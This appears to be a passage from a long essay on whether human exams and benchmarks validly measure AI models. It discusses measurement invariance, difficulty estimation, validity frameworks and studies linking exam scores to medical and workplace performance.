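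This is a good argument for reporting whether a model passed, as long as the claim is only about the exam. The claim that GPT-4 scored above the pass mark on the bar exam was true and informative. To claim that GPT-4 is as competent as a newly qualified lawyer, we would also need evidence about the skills and conduct that law schools, supervisors and licensing authorities check in people.

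## Do models find the same questions hard as people do?

Both sides in the argument over GPT-4's percentile assumed that a score of 298 on the bar exam meant the same for GPT-4 as for a law graduate. Equal scores indicate equal ability only if the questions measure ability in the same way for both.

This condition is called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that the psychologist William Meredith published in 1993:

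F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

X stands for a test-taker's answers, and F for how probable each possible set of answers is. The condition is that once we know someone's ability, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers any further. A mathematics question that relies on the rules of cricket breaks this condition, because a pupil in Mumbai has a better chance of getting it right than an equally able pupil in Oslo. Test makers call such a failure on a single question differential item functioning, which *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) checks for in an exam written by a language model. Groups can differ in average score and still meet the condition. For example, models could outscore people on every question, as long as they answered the way more able people would.

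The Rasch model shows what that way is. It gives a candidate with an ability of 1.5 a 92% chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 38% chance on one of difficulty 2. Now suppose an AI model gets 75% right at both levels. On a paper with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, a person would need an ability of about 2.16 to match its total:

| | Easy questions (−1) | Hard questions (2) | Whole paper |
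|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate of ability 1.5 | 92% | 38% | 65% |
| Candidate of ability 2.16 | 96% | 54% | 75% |
| AI model | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The second candidate and the AI model tie on this paper, but they wouldn't on others. If 40 of 50 questions were easy, she would get about 44 right on average and the model 37 or 38. If 40 were hard, she would get about 31, while the model's score would stay the same. No single ability estimate describes the model, because its results on the easy questions suggest an ability of 0.1 and its results on the hard ones suggest 3.1.

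### Whole gaokao papers, marked blind

Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) reported a similar pattern in *GAOKAO-EVAL*. They gave models China's 2024 gaokao papers in nine subjects. To prevent contamination, they chose models released before the exam. They removed the pictures from the Chinese, mathematics and English papers but kept them in the other subjects for models that could read images.

The team recruited 54 experienced gaokao examiners to mark the answers and didn't tell them that the answers came from AI. At least three examiners marked each question, and the team averaged their marks.

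On one set of papers, the highest science total was 468.5 out of 750, by WQX, a model that the team had trained on millions of exam questions. GPT-4o got 467. The leaders in the 2026 test described earlier got 708, so these results come from much weaker models than today's.

Lei and colleagues found that the models' scores depended only weakly on how hard a question was. Models did about as well on the last question of a paper as on the first, although the last was harder, and their scores varied widely between questions of similar difficulty. When the team compared the scores with a Rasch curve, R² was −0.23. This statistic measures how well a curve predicts the data:

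R² = 1 − (squared errors of the curve) / (squared errors from always predicting the average)

A perfect curve scores 1. A score of −0.23 means the errors were 23% larger than if the team had ignored difficulty and predicted the average score every time.

The difficulty ratings are the weak point of this analysis because they didn't come from candidates' results. The team combined annotators' ratings with scores from Elo, the system used to rank chess players. The Elo scores were based partly on language models' comparisons of pairs of questions. The final ratings correlated at up to 0.94 with experts' ratings, but experts can also be wrong about what candidates find hard.

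The team also didn't fit the same curve to real candidates' answers, so we don't know how well it describes people. Even someone who follows the Rasch model exactly will get some easy questions wrong and some hard ones right. If the questions are marked right or wrong, and their difficulties are centred on that person's ability with a standard deviation of one, the expected R² is only about 0.17. The reported −0.23 is clearly worse, but part of the gap could come from the ratings or from how the team converted them to the Rasch scale.

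The fit improved when Lei and colleagues replaced the difficulty ratings with the number of tokens that OpenAI's o1 used to reason about each question. R² rose to 0.10, fairly close to 0.17. They concluded that researchers need difficulty measures designed for models. This is reasonable, but the better fit doesn't show that models resemble people. A reasoning model tends to keep going when it is stuck, so long reasoning suggests that it may get the question wrong. o1 also came out after the exam, so the team's protection against contamination didn't cover this experiment.

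Lei and colleagues also reported inconsistent marking in over 32% of cases, but their measure counts the share of scores that are more than one standard deviation from the average for that model and subject. About 32% of scores are that far from the average in any set that follows a bell curve, even if all the markers agree. They attributed the inconsistency to models' strange answers, such as an invented ancient Chinese poem and a whole passage copied out when the question asked for a short summary.

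The measure seems to reflect how much a model's marks varied from question to question, and it may not compare markers. Its highest value, 41.18% in politics, is 7 out of 17, and the study lists 17 politics questions. The examples show that some answers were hard to mark, but the percentage is not evidence that the teachers disagreed.

### Models answering as themselves

Later studies used real test-takers' results. In some, models answered the questions normally, while in others they imitated students or estimated how hard people would find a question. These are separate skills, just as a teacher can know which questions her pupils will miss and still get all of them right herself. Only the models' own answers can show directly whether an exam works the same way for them as for people.

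In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 open-weight models on 1,053 multiple-choice questions. About half came from reading, history and economics tests for American schoolchildren, and the rest from Cambridge reading exams for learners of English. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct option, averaged over four orders of the options. This is more informative than recording only whether the model answered correctly.

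If models and people found the same questions hard, these probabilities would be highest on the questions that most people answered correctly. The correlation was strongest on the easiest group of Cambridge questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. Most of the other correlations were weaker. On some history questions for fourth-graders (aged about 9 or 10), a few models were more confident on the ones that children found harder. Larger models didn't match people more closely than smaller ones did, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

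Models and people also differed in which wrong answers they chose. Test writers include options that tempt people who half understand a topic, but large models rarely chose the same ones. On nearly every group of questions, the models predicted people's choices no better than a rule that treats all wrong options as equally likely.

Säuberli and colleagues adjusted each model's confidence to match people's answers as closely as possible, using the same questions they tested it on, so these results are close to a best case. But the largest model had 72 billion parameters, and the models had to answer with a letter without reasoning first. Models that reason might make different mistakes.

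Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, included reasoning models. They treated more than 20 models as a class of students and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for that class. The questions came from the American SAT, a medical licensing exam and the Cambridge reading exams. Many questions that people found hard were easy for the models, and question difficulty for the models matched difficulty for people poorly. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because a class of about 20 is too small to measure a question's difficulty precisely.

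*Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compared how three models and students at eight levels of socioeconomic status answered Brazil's ENEM exam. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, which was trained on Portuguese text. In three of the four subjects, the models' answers were closer to those of richer students.

The models' answers overlapped more with those of richer students mostly because both got more questions right, and so often chose the same option. Students' accuracy alone explained 89% of the variation in how far their answers overlapped with GPT-3.5's, and adding their socioeconomic status didn't improve the prediction. Locatelli and colleagues concluded that the models didn't represent any group of Brazilian students.

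The results by subject also fit no group:

| Share of questions right | Mathematics | Natural sciences | Humanities | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest students | 27% | 24% | 66% | 68% |
| Richest students | 68% | 60% | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 71% | 93% | 84% |

GPT-4 beat the richest group of students in two subjects, but in mathematics it did worse than the poorest group. The study describes the student figures as averages, but each one equals a whole number of questions, which would be very unlikely for averages over many thousands of students. The figures are more likely to be the share of questions on which each group's most common answer was right, which can be well above a typical student's score.

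ENEM scores each subject separately, so an unusual mix of strengths across subjects doesn't by itself break measurement invariance. That condition concerns the questions within a subject, and the overlap figures are weak evidence about whether it holds. A model and a good student can agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, and still miss different ones.

### Models imitating students

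Exam boards normally try out new questions on people, which is slow and risks leaking the questions, so they would like to use models instead. But a capable model is a poor substitute for students unless it can make realistic student mistakes.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, used 15 questions on subtracting fractions that 536 American middle-school students had answered. They first asked each of eight model set-ups 536 times to predict a typical student's answers. The students produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five, and nearly two thirds of its simulated students got everything right.

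The researchers then gave each simulated student a profile listing which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, it had mastered. With randomly chosen profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 133 patterns. The rank correlation between simulated and real difficulty rose most for Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode, from 0.24 to 0.86, and reached 0.90 when the mix of profiles matched that of the real students.

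This is good news for exam boards, but it doesn't show that Gemini finds fractions hard as children do. The profiles given to Gemini stated what each child couldn't do, and experts had chosen the five skills because the questions depend on them. The test was also short and covered one narrow topic. Zhou and colleagues cite *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 on a broader range of school mathematics, with models playing pupils at four levels of achievement.

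Simulated people tend to be too competent when they aren't given detailed profiles. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, found this with a questionnaire that asks people about their digital skills instead of testing them. They compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 personas of matching age, sex, education and region, all played by one model. On the computer questions, 14% of the adults chose the lowest answer every time, but none of the personas did.

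The personas' answers were also less random than the Rasch model predicts, whereas Lei and colleagues found the opposite on the gaokao. So AI models can depart from the human pattern in either direction, depending on the task.

### Models estimating difficulty

Asking a model to rate a question's difficulty tests how well it predicts what people find hard. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate 1,031 ENEM questions from 1 to 10. Unlike Lei and colleagues, they could check the ratings against official difficulties calculated from candidates' answers.

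The models tended to rate the questions as easier than they were. Among the largest errors, 92% were underestimates. With each model's best prompt, the highest rank correlation with the official difficulties was 0.37. The best model had a typical error of 1.40 points, which is worse than the 1.19 from always guessing the average difficulty. Adding a constant to a model's ratings can correct the general underestimation, but it can't fix the order of the questions. The models were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had translated the questions into English and replaced the pictures with descriptions.

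On other exams the correlations were somewhat higher. The table shows the best model from Brant and colleagues and from Li and colleagues on each exam, with two results from Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*:

| Exam | Questions | Model | Rank correlation with people's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEM | 1,031 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 |
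| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.50 |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | GPT-4.1 | 0.49 |
| US medical licensing | 667 | GPT-5 | 0.36 |
| US medical licensing | 201 of the same 667 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 |
| US physician assistants | 158 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.49 |

A model that does well on an exam isn't necessarily good at judging how hard the questions are for students. On SAT mathematics, GPT-5's difficulty ratings correlated at 0.25 with students' results, compared with 0.55 for the older and weaker GPT-4o. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports a similar problem on a large reading and writing test, where GPT-4.1 gave the most accurate ratings and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

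Xiong and colleagues got better results from weaker models by asking them which of two questions was harder. After adding information from models' attempts at the questions, they matched Claude Opus 5's ratings using only open-weight models, which an exam board can run without sending secret questions to another company. The attempts added little to the benefit from the comparisons, as we would expect if models and people struggle with different questions.

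People aren't reliable judges of difficulty either. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts' ratings agreed only moderately with real results, and panels that set pass marks by the Angoff method depend on similar judgements. A model's poor ratings are a reason not to let it set a pass mark alone, but they are little help in interpreting its own exam score.

### Should people stop giving AI human tests?

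Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it was dead. They argue that researchers who can't show that a human test works the same way for models should instead develop tests of traits that matter in models.

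Sühr and colleagues ran their own check with a personality questionnaire. In people, a trait called open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variation in answers to whether they are inventive. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, it explained about 6%. The comparison is imperfect because runs of one model differ partly by chance, whereas people differ in personality. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute.

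They also explain that an average score close to people's is weak evidence that a model answers like a person. People's averages for personality traits are often near 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a program that answered "neutral" to everything would score exactly 3.

Exam marks are harder to earn by accident, and they can be useful even if models and people share no trait at all. A pocket calculator would get full marks on an arithmetic test. We can say so, and rely on it for our accounts, without deciding whether it has mathematical ability. Claims about exam scores differ in how much they assume:

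| Claim about a model | Does it need measurement invariance? |
|---|---|
| It got 75 out of 100 on this paper | No |
| It outscored 80% of the candidates on this paper | No |
| It would get about 75% on all questions of this kind from the syllabus | No, but the paper must be a fair sample of them |
| It has the same ability as a candidate who got 75 | Yes |
| Its ability on the ENEM scale is 1.73 | Yes |

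The third claim is often the most useful. The margins of error given earlier for random samples of questions don't depend on a theory of ability, so they apply equally to people and models. But to predict a model's score on a harder exam, or on one topic within the syllabus, we need its own results on such questions, because we can't assume it will lose marks where a person would.

Sühr and colleagues partly accept this reply, agreeing that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and that the rankings often hold up on new versions of a test. But they point out that this depends on the models having similar training data. People and models learn in very different ways, so a model that beats a group of people on one task may lose to them on another.

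Their objection is therefore convincing against the last two claims in the table, but not the first three. Taschetto and Fileto correctly calculated a figure of 1.73 for GPT-4o on ENEM from its answers, but nobody has shown that this figure means the same thing as it would for a Brazilian school-leaver. The mismatches that Säuberli and colleagues and Li and colleagues found on other exams give reason to doubt that it does.

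### When there are hardly any wrong answers

Researchers can tell which questions a model finds hard only if it gets some wrong. Claude got none wrong on the Korean English and mathematics papers in November 2026, so its results there can't be compared with the difficulty of the questions. The results are consistent with a test-taker who finds the same questions hard as people do but is far more able. Under the Rasch model, someone with an ability of 6 has a 98% chance of correctly answering even a question of difficulty 2. The results are equally consistent with a model that has weaknesses the papers didn't test.

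A few mistakes aren't much more informative. Suppose a model misses two of 45 questions, and both are among the 15 that people found hardest. That would happen 11% of the time even if the model's mistakes were random.

Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with simulated students. When nearly all the students answered correctly, the researchers could hardly tell easy questions from hard ones, and their difficulty estimates were far too low. In the personality study, Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 questions from the analysis because GPT-4 answered each one the same way on every run.

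When a model answers every question correctly, its probabilities and the length of its reasoning can still vary between questions. However, Säuberli and colleagues found that large models put almost all their probability on one option, and long reasoning may reflect careful checking as well as difficulty. The alternative is to use harder questions, but for the best models these may have to come from research mathematics, where few people can answer them and there is no large group of candidates to compare with.

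## Does a high exam score predict performance outside the exam?

A hospital considering an AI model for diagnosis needs to know how the model will do with patients, when it has no list of five possible answers to choose from. The hospital has little reason to care which exam questions the model finds hard. An exam score is evidence of how the model will do with patients only if several assumptions hold.

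### Four links from answers to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treated such assumptions as a chain in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains the chain's four links for tests of medical skill: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a model scores 92% on a new medical licensing exam with 300 multiple-choice questions.

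Scoring turns the model's answers into the 92% score. It fails if the answer key contains mistakes or a program misreads which option the model chose.

Generalization means inferring from a model's 92% on this exam paper that it would score about 92% on everything the examiners could have asked from the syllabus. With 300 questions drawn at random, the margin of error is about three points either way. The inference fails if the paper leaves out part of the syllabus or if the model has already seen the questions.

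Extrapolation is the step from exam questions to real tasks. It assumes that a model able to answer questions about chest pain can also diagnose a man who walks in with chest pain.

The decision is whether the hospital should use the model. Even a model that diagnoses patients well could be a bad choice if its rare mistakes are deadly, or if doctors stop checking its advice. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA is often high in men without cancer, which leads to unnecessary biopsies, and because treating the cancers the test finds often doesn't help.

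| Link | Exam features that strengthen it | What the paper can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Checked answer keys, mark schemes, trained markers | Little, if the marking is good |
| Generalization | A blueprint, enough questions, an unseen paper | Whether the model can do anything outside the syllabus |
| Extrapolation | Realistic cases, marks for reasoning | Whether success on paper carries over to patients |
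| Decision | An expert panel's pass mark | Whether using the model does more good than harm |

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow Kane's comparison of the links to the spans of a bridge: if one fails, you can't cross. Another thousand questions or a second marker would strengthen only the first two spans. Examiners can make extrapolation more plausible by writing realistic cases, but they need results from outside the exam to test it, because the exam only records answers to exam questions.

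### What does the score measure?

An older account of validity starts with the ability being tested rather than how the score is used. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that researchers write down what their theory predicts about an ability and then check whether test scores fit those predictions. They called these linked predictions a nomological network.

If the medical licensing exam measures clinical reasoning, models that score higher on it should also do better on other medical tests and with patients. Their exam scores should be less closely related to their scores on a history quiz. If exam scores were as closely related to history scores as to medical performance, the exam would probably be measuring some general ability, or the size of the models.

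Both accounts have supporters in AI evaluation, and the philosopher Timo Freiesleben has argued for each. He and Zezulka adopt Kane's approach for machine-learning benchmarks in general. They recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it depends on, gathering evidence on each, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

For claims that a language model can reason, however, Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, because Kane's chain gives researchers little help in saying what reasoning is. He also rejects a third account, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, which holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. This is hard to establish for a language model.

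Freiesleben suggests starting from an established theory of human abilities, so that a word like "reasoning" keeps its usual meaning. He admits that this theory may not fit models, and the evidence that models and people find different questions hard gives some support to that concern.

The two accounts are compatible, and which matters more depends on the claim. A hospital choosing a tool needs to check Kane's chain. A company that says its model reasons like a doctor also needs to show that the model's scores follow the pattern expected from a measure of clinical reasoning.

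### What licensing exams predict about doctors

For people, there is some evidence that exam scores predict performance outside the exam. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) compared the US Medical Licensing Examination scores of 1,744 doctors with the records of 150,907 patients they treated in Pennsylvania hospitals. Each patient had one of five conditions, such as pneumonia or a stroke.

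Patients whose doctor scored one standard deviation higher had 6% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and other illnesses. About 27 in every 1,000 patients died in hospital, so 6% lower odds would mean roughly 25 deaths per 1,000 instead of 27. The 95% confidence interval is 1% to 11% lower odds.

The study has limits. The team worked at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam. Doctors with high scores may also differ from others in ways the data don't include. All the doctors had passed, so the results don't show how people who failed would have done.

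Other evidence is mixed. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in two British postgraduate exams to later sanctions. But *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* includes a study that found no association between scores on the first part of the American exam and ratings of trainee paediatricians. Scores often predict later exam results better than they predict supervisors' opinions. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* adds that patients' survival depends on a whole team, so crediting it to one doctor's exam score is too simple.

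We can't apply even the favourable results to models. Cook and Hatala note that, strictly speaking, evidence of validity applies only to the group and purpose for which researchers collected it. Doctors' scores may predict their performance outside the exam partly because doctors who know more medicine have also learned more on the wards, and models have had no such training.

### From exam questions to hospital records

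In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested the link directly for models, using MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the American licensing exam. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found 10 patient records from a large academic hospital in which a doctor's plan included that drug or diagnosis. They compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the records.

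The first three columns of figures below come from their results. The last is calculated from the other three, assuming every question counts equally.

| Model | MedQA | Patient records | Records, if the matching question was right | Records, if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
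| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

MedQA scores did not predict how well these seven models did on the records. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam questions and first on the records. The correlation between the two scores is −0.06, and it is still only 0.18 without GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the records.

This is worse than the usual pattern in machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a case in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same.

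Within a single model, though, the questions were more informative than Alaa and colleagues suggest. On average, models got 45% of the matching records right when they had answered the question correctly and 23% when they hadn't. A wrong answer was therefore a fairly good sign that the model would fail on the record, although models failed more often than not even after a right answer. Alaa and colleagues concluded that a right answer predicts little because accuracy on the records after a right answer was only slightly higher than the model's overall accuracy on them. But the overall figure includes the cases that followed right answers, so this comparison understates the difference.

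The records were harder in several ways. They came without answer options, and adding options to the MedQA questions also lowered the models' accuracy. Hospital notes mention far more medical concepts than exam cases do, many of them irrelevant to the decision. Compared with real practice, MedQA also has proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment. An exam board could fix that imbalance with a better blueprint, but it would still have to decide how much irrelevant detail to put in a question.

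The experiment was a demonstration that used seven old models and one hospital. Matching by the answer is also crude, because a drug can appear in a patient's plan for reasons unrelated to the exam question. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run such checks themselves and publish only how well each benchmark predicts results on their own records, so that they don't have to share patients' data.

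### Good advice that didn't reach the patient

A model could do well on hospital records and still be little use to someone at home with a headache. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind of everyday use, run at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on what each patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. Some could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

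When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

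In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

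Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were relevant, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant ones.

Bean, Payne and colleagues also gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually reached the approximate pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

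The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap itself. Each scenario had only about two dozen exam questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points. That much noise could hide a moderate relationship, but it can't explain why the models did so much better alone than with users on the same scenarios.

A better sample of exam questions wouldn't have predicted this failure, because medical knowledge wasn't the main problem. Exam questions supply the relevant facts that a doctor would have to get from the patient. The researchers also replaced the human users with a language model, a cheaper test that still includes a conversation. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and they struggled with different scenarios.

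The participants weren't ill, and real fear might make people read the advice more carefully or less carefully. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. In the simulated psychiatric consultations of *MentalHospital* (2026), the best language models were rated higher than human experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 to 2.54) and choice of treatment (3.48 to 2.96), but lower for interviewing (3.72 to 4.25). On objective measures of clinical skill, medical trainees outscored the strongest specialized medical model by 27 points. The comparison doesn't include exam scores, so we can't tell whether exam scores would have predicted these results.

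### Exams made from office work

Another way to strengthen extrapolation is to make the exam more like the job. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, took 2,058 core tasks, such as working out how much tax a client owes, from the US government's list of what people do at work. The tasks came from 123 occupations in business, management and computing. A language model then wrote a practical exam for each suitable task, along with the materials, the answer key and a program to mark the answers.

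Only 149 of the tasks, or 7%, were suitable for a text-only exam without tools such as a spreadsheet or a web browser. The leading models had median scores of 65% to 79% and were weakest at handling data and financial calculations. Models from 2024 averaged 40.5%, while those from 2025 averaged 66%.

The content of these exams is more relevant to work than that of a general knowledge test, and the exams are cheap to update. But they leave out 93% of the tasks, which, unlike the rest, need tools, images or other people. The researchers checked each marking program by confirming that it gave the answer key full marks, but this check can't reveal a mistake that appears in both the program and the key. They acknowledge that they still have to validate the exams. Until someone compares the scores with how well models do the actual work, we don't know whether a model that gets 79% on the tax exam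 can prepare a client's tax return.

### Do scores on different tests go together?

Comparing models' scores on several benchmarks is much easier than testing the models in real jobs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares scores on 19 short tasks, including tracking objects as people swap them and answering questions about a table of penguins. The scores come from a public leaderboard of downloadable models.

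Rank correlations between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. If scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that the better of two models on one task would also be better on the other about 73% of the time.

A high correlation between two medical tests would be weak evidence that they measure medical ability, because models' scores on most tests are correlated anyway. Much of this correlation is due to model size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

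He then looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain all 19 scores. With a standard method from psychology, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it partly reflected model size. His own method includes size and rescales the scores, because improvement slows near 0% and 100%. It found three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. A version with the rescaling but without size gave almost the same split, so the rescaling seems to explain why the two methods gave different results.

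Kearns also tested how well these estimated abilities predicted results on a task he had left out. He fitted the prediction on the weaker 80% of models and checked it on the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his method, 1.47 with an existing one and 3.56 with model size alone. The difference between the first two wasn't statistically significant. Results on other tasks were therefore much better predictors than model size alone. But all 19 tasks are questions with a correct answer, and the study doesn't show whether the estimated abilities predict how well models do a job.

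### How often benchmark builders check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that the builders of only 53.4% had given any evidence that their scores measured what they claimed. This standard was easy to meet, since the reviewers accepted either an experiment or an argument that the questions reflected real use.

| What the builders did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
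| Gave some evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Made a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were for concepts that experts define differently, such as harmlessness. A test builder who hasn't settled on a definition can't say what a high score should predict.

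The 29 reviewers read papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. The 16% figure is probably more reliable than the 53.4%, because it is easier to see whether a paper reports a margin of error than to judge whether an argument counts as evidence.

### Does the exam format improve the prediction?

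Nobody seems to have shown that an exam-format score predicts performance outside the exam better than plain accuracy on the same questions. Alaa and colleagues and Bean, Payne and colleagues both used MedQA, a benchmark of separate questions. Their results cast doubt on multiple-choice medical questions, but they don't show whether a full licensing exam, scored with its official weights, would have predicted performance any better.

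To find out, researchers would need to give many models the same exam, score the answers both as a whole exam and as separate questions, and then measure how well the models do a real task. The exam score would be the better predictor if it correlated more closely with the real-task results than accuracy on the separate questions did.

Showing that one score predicts performance on the real task better than the other would take more models than most studies use, because the two scores are usually so similar. Suppose performance on the real task has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy and 0.6 with the exam score, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Researchers would need nearly 60 models, compared with the seven Alaa and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if many of the models were versions of one another.

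Predictions also have little room to improve when the two scores rank models in almost the same order, as they did in LiveK12Bench. Exam features that change the models' answers, such as a shared token budget for the whole exam, might have a better chance of improving predictions, because they produce information that plain accuracy doesn't contain.

Medical licensing exams also have a ceiling effect. The leading models get near-perfect scores, so the scores can't predict which of them will be best with patients.

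### The case against professional exams

*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023) appeared soon after OpenAI announced GPT-4's exam results. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the results were very weak evidence of how well the model would do in a profession.

Their first reason was contamination. GPT-4 could regularly solve easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the ones they tried that were published after 12 September. Its training data ended around that time. OpenAI had checked the training data for exam questions by searching for matching strings of 50 characters, which would miss a question if its names and numbers had been changed.

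They also argued that contamination can mislead even if a model has never seen the exact questions. Any two bar exam questions are more like each other than either is like a lawyer's work. Training on past exams can therefore raise a model's score on a new exam by more than it improves the model's legal work, so using a new exam protects what Kane calls generalization but not extrapolation.

Finally, they said that professional exams put too much weight on knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little on practical skills, which are harder to test. *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* (Reiter, 2025) makes a similar complaint about benchmarks in general. Reiter notes that few people use language models to solve the kinds of mathematics and science problems that fill the best-known benchmarks.

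Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that models could pass exams with much shallower reasoning than people need, which is hard to defend now that models get full marks on new Olympiad problems. Their point about practical skills has held up better. They recommended studying how professionals work with AI tools instead of comparing the tools with professionals. The Oxford trial similarly studied patients using AI tools, and found a failure that scores on the exam questions hadn't predicted.

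### The case for exams

The best reason to keep using exams is that AI companies don't write them. A company that builds its own benchmark can choose tasks that suit its model, while a licensing board writes its exam to protect patients or clients. According to *Assessing professional competence in optometry*, tests for a professional qualification must also be transparent, defensible and equitable, because the consequences for candidates are so serious.

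Exams are also easy for the public to understand, and some slightly predict real outcomes for people, which most AI benchmarks haven't been shown to do. These are good reasons to trust a licensing exam as a measure of what a model knows about medicine. That makes the score useful to a hospital, because a model that doesn't know the right treatment can't recommend it reliably. In the comparison with patient records, models did much worse on a case when they had got the matching exam question wrong.

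A high score therefore isn't enough to approve a model, although a low score is a good reason to reject one. A hospital could use the exam to rule out weak models and then test the rest with the people who would use them. This test needn't be expensive. The Oxford researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in total, although that doesn't include the doctors' and researchers' time.
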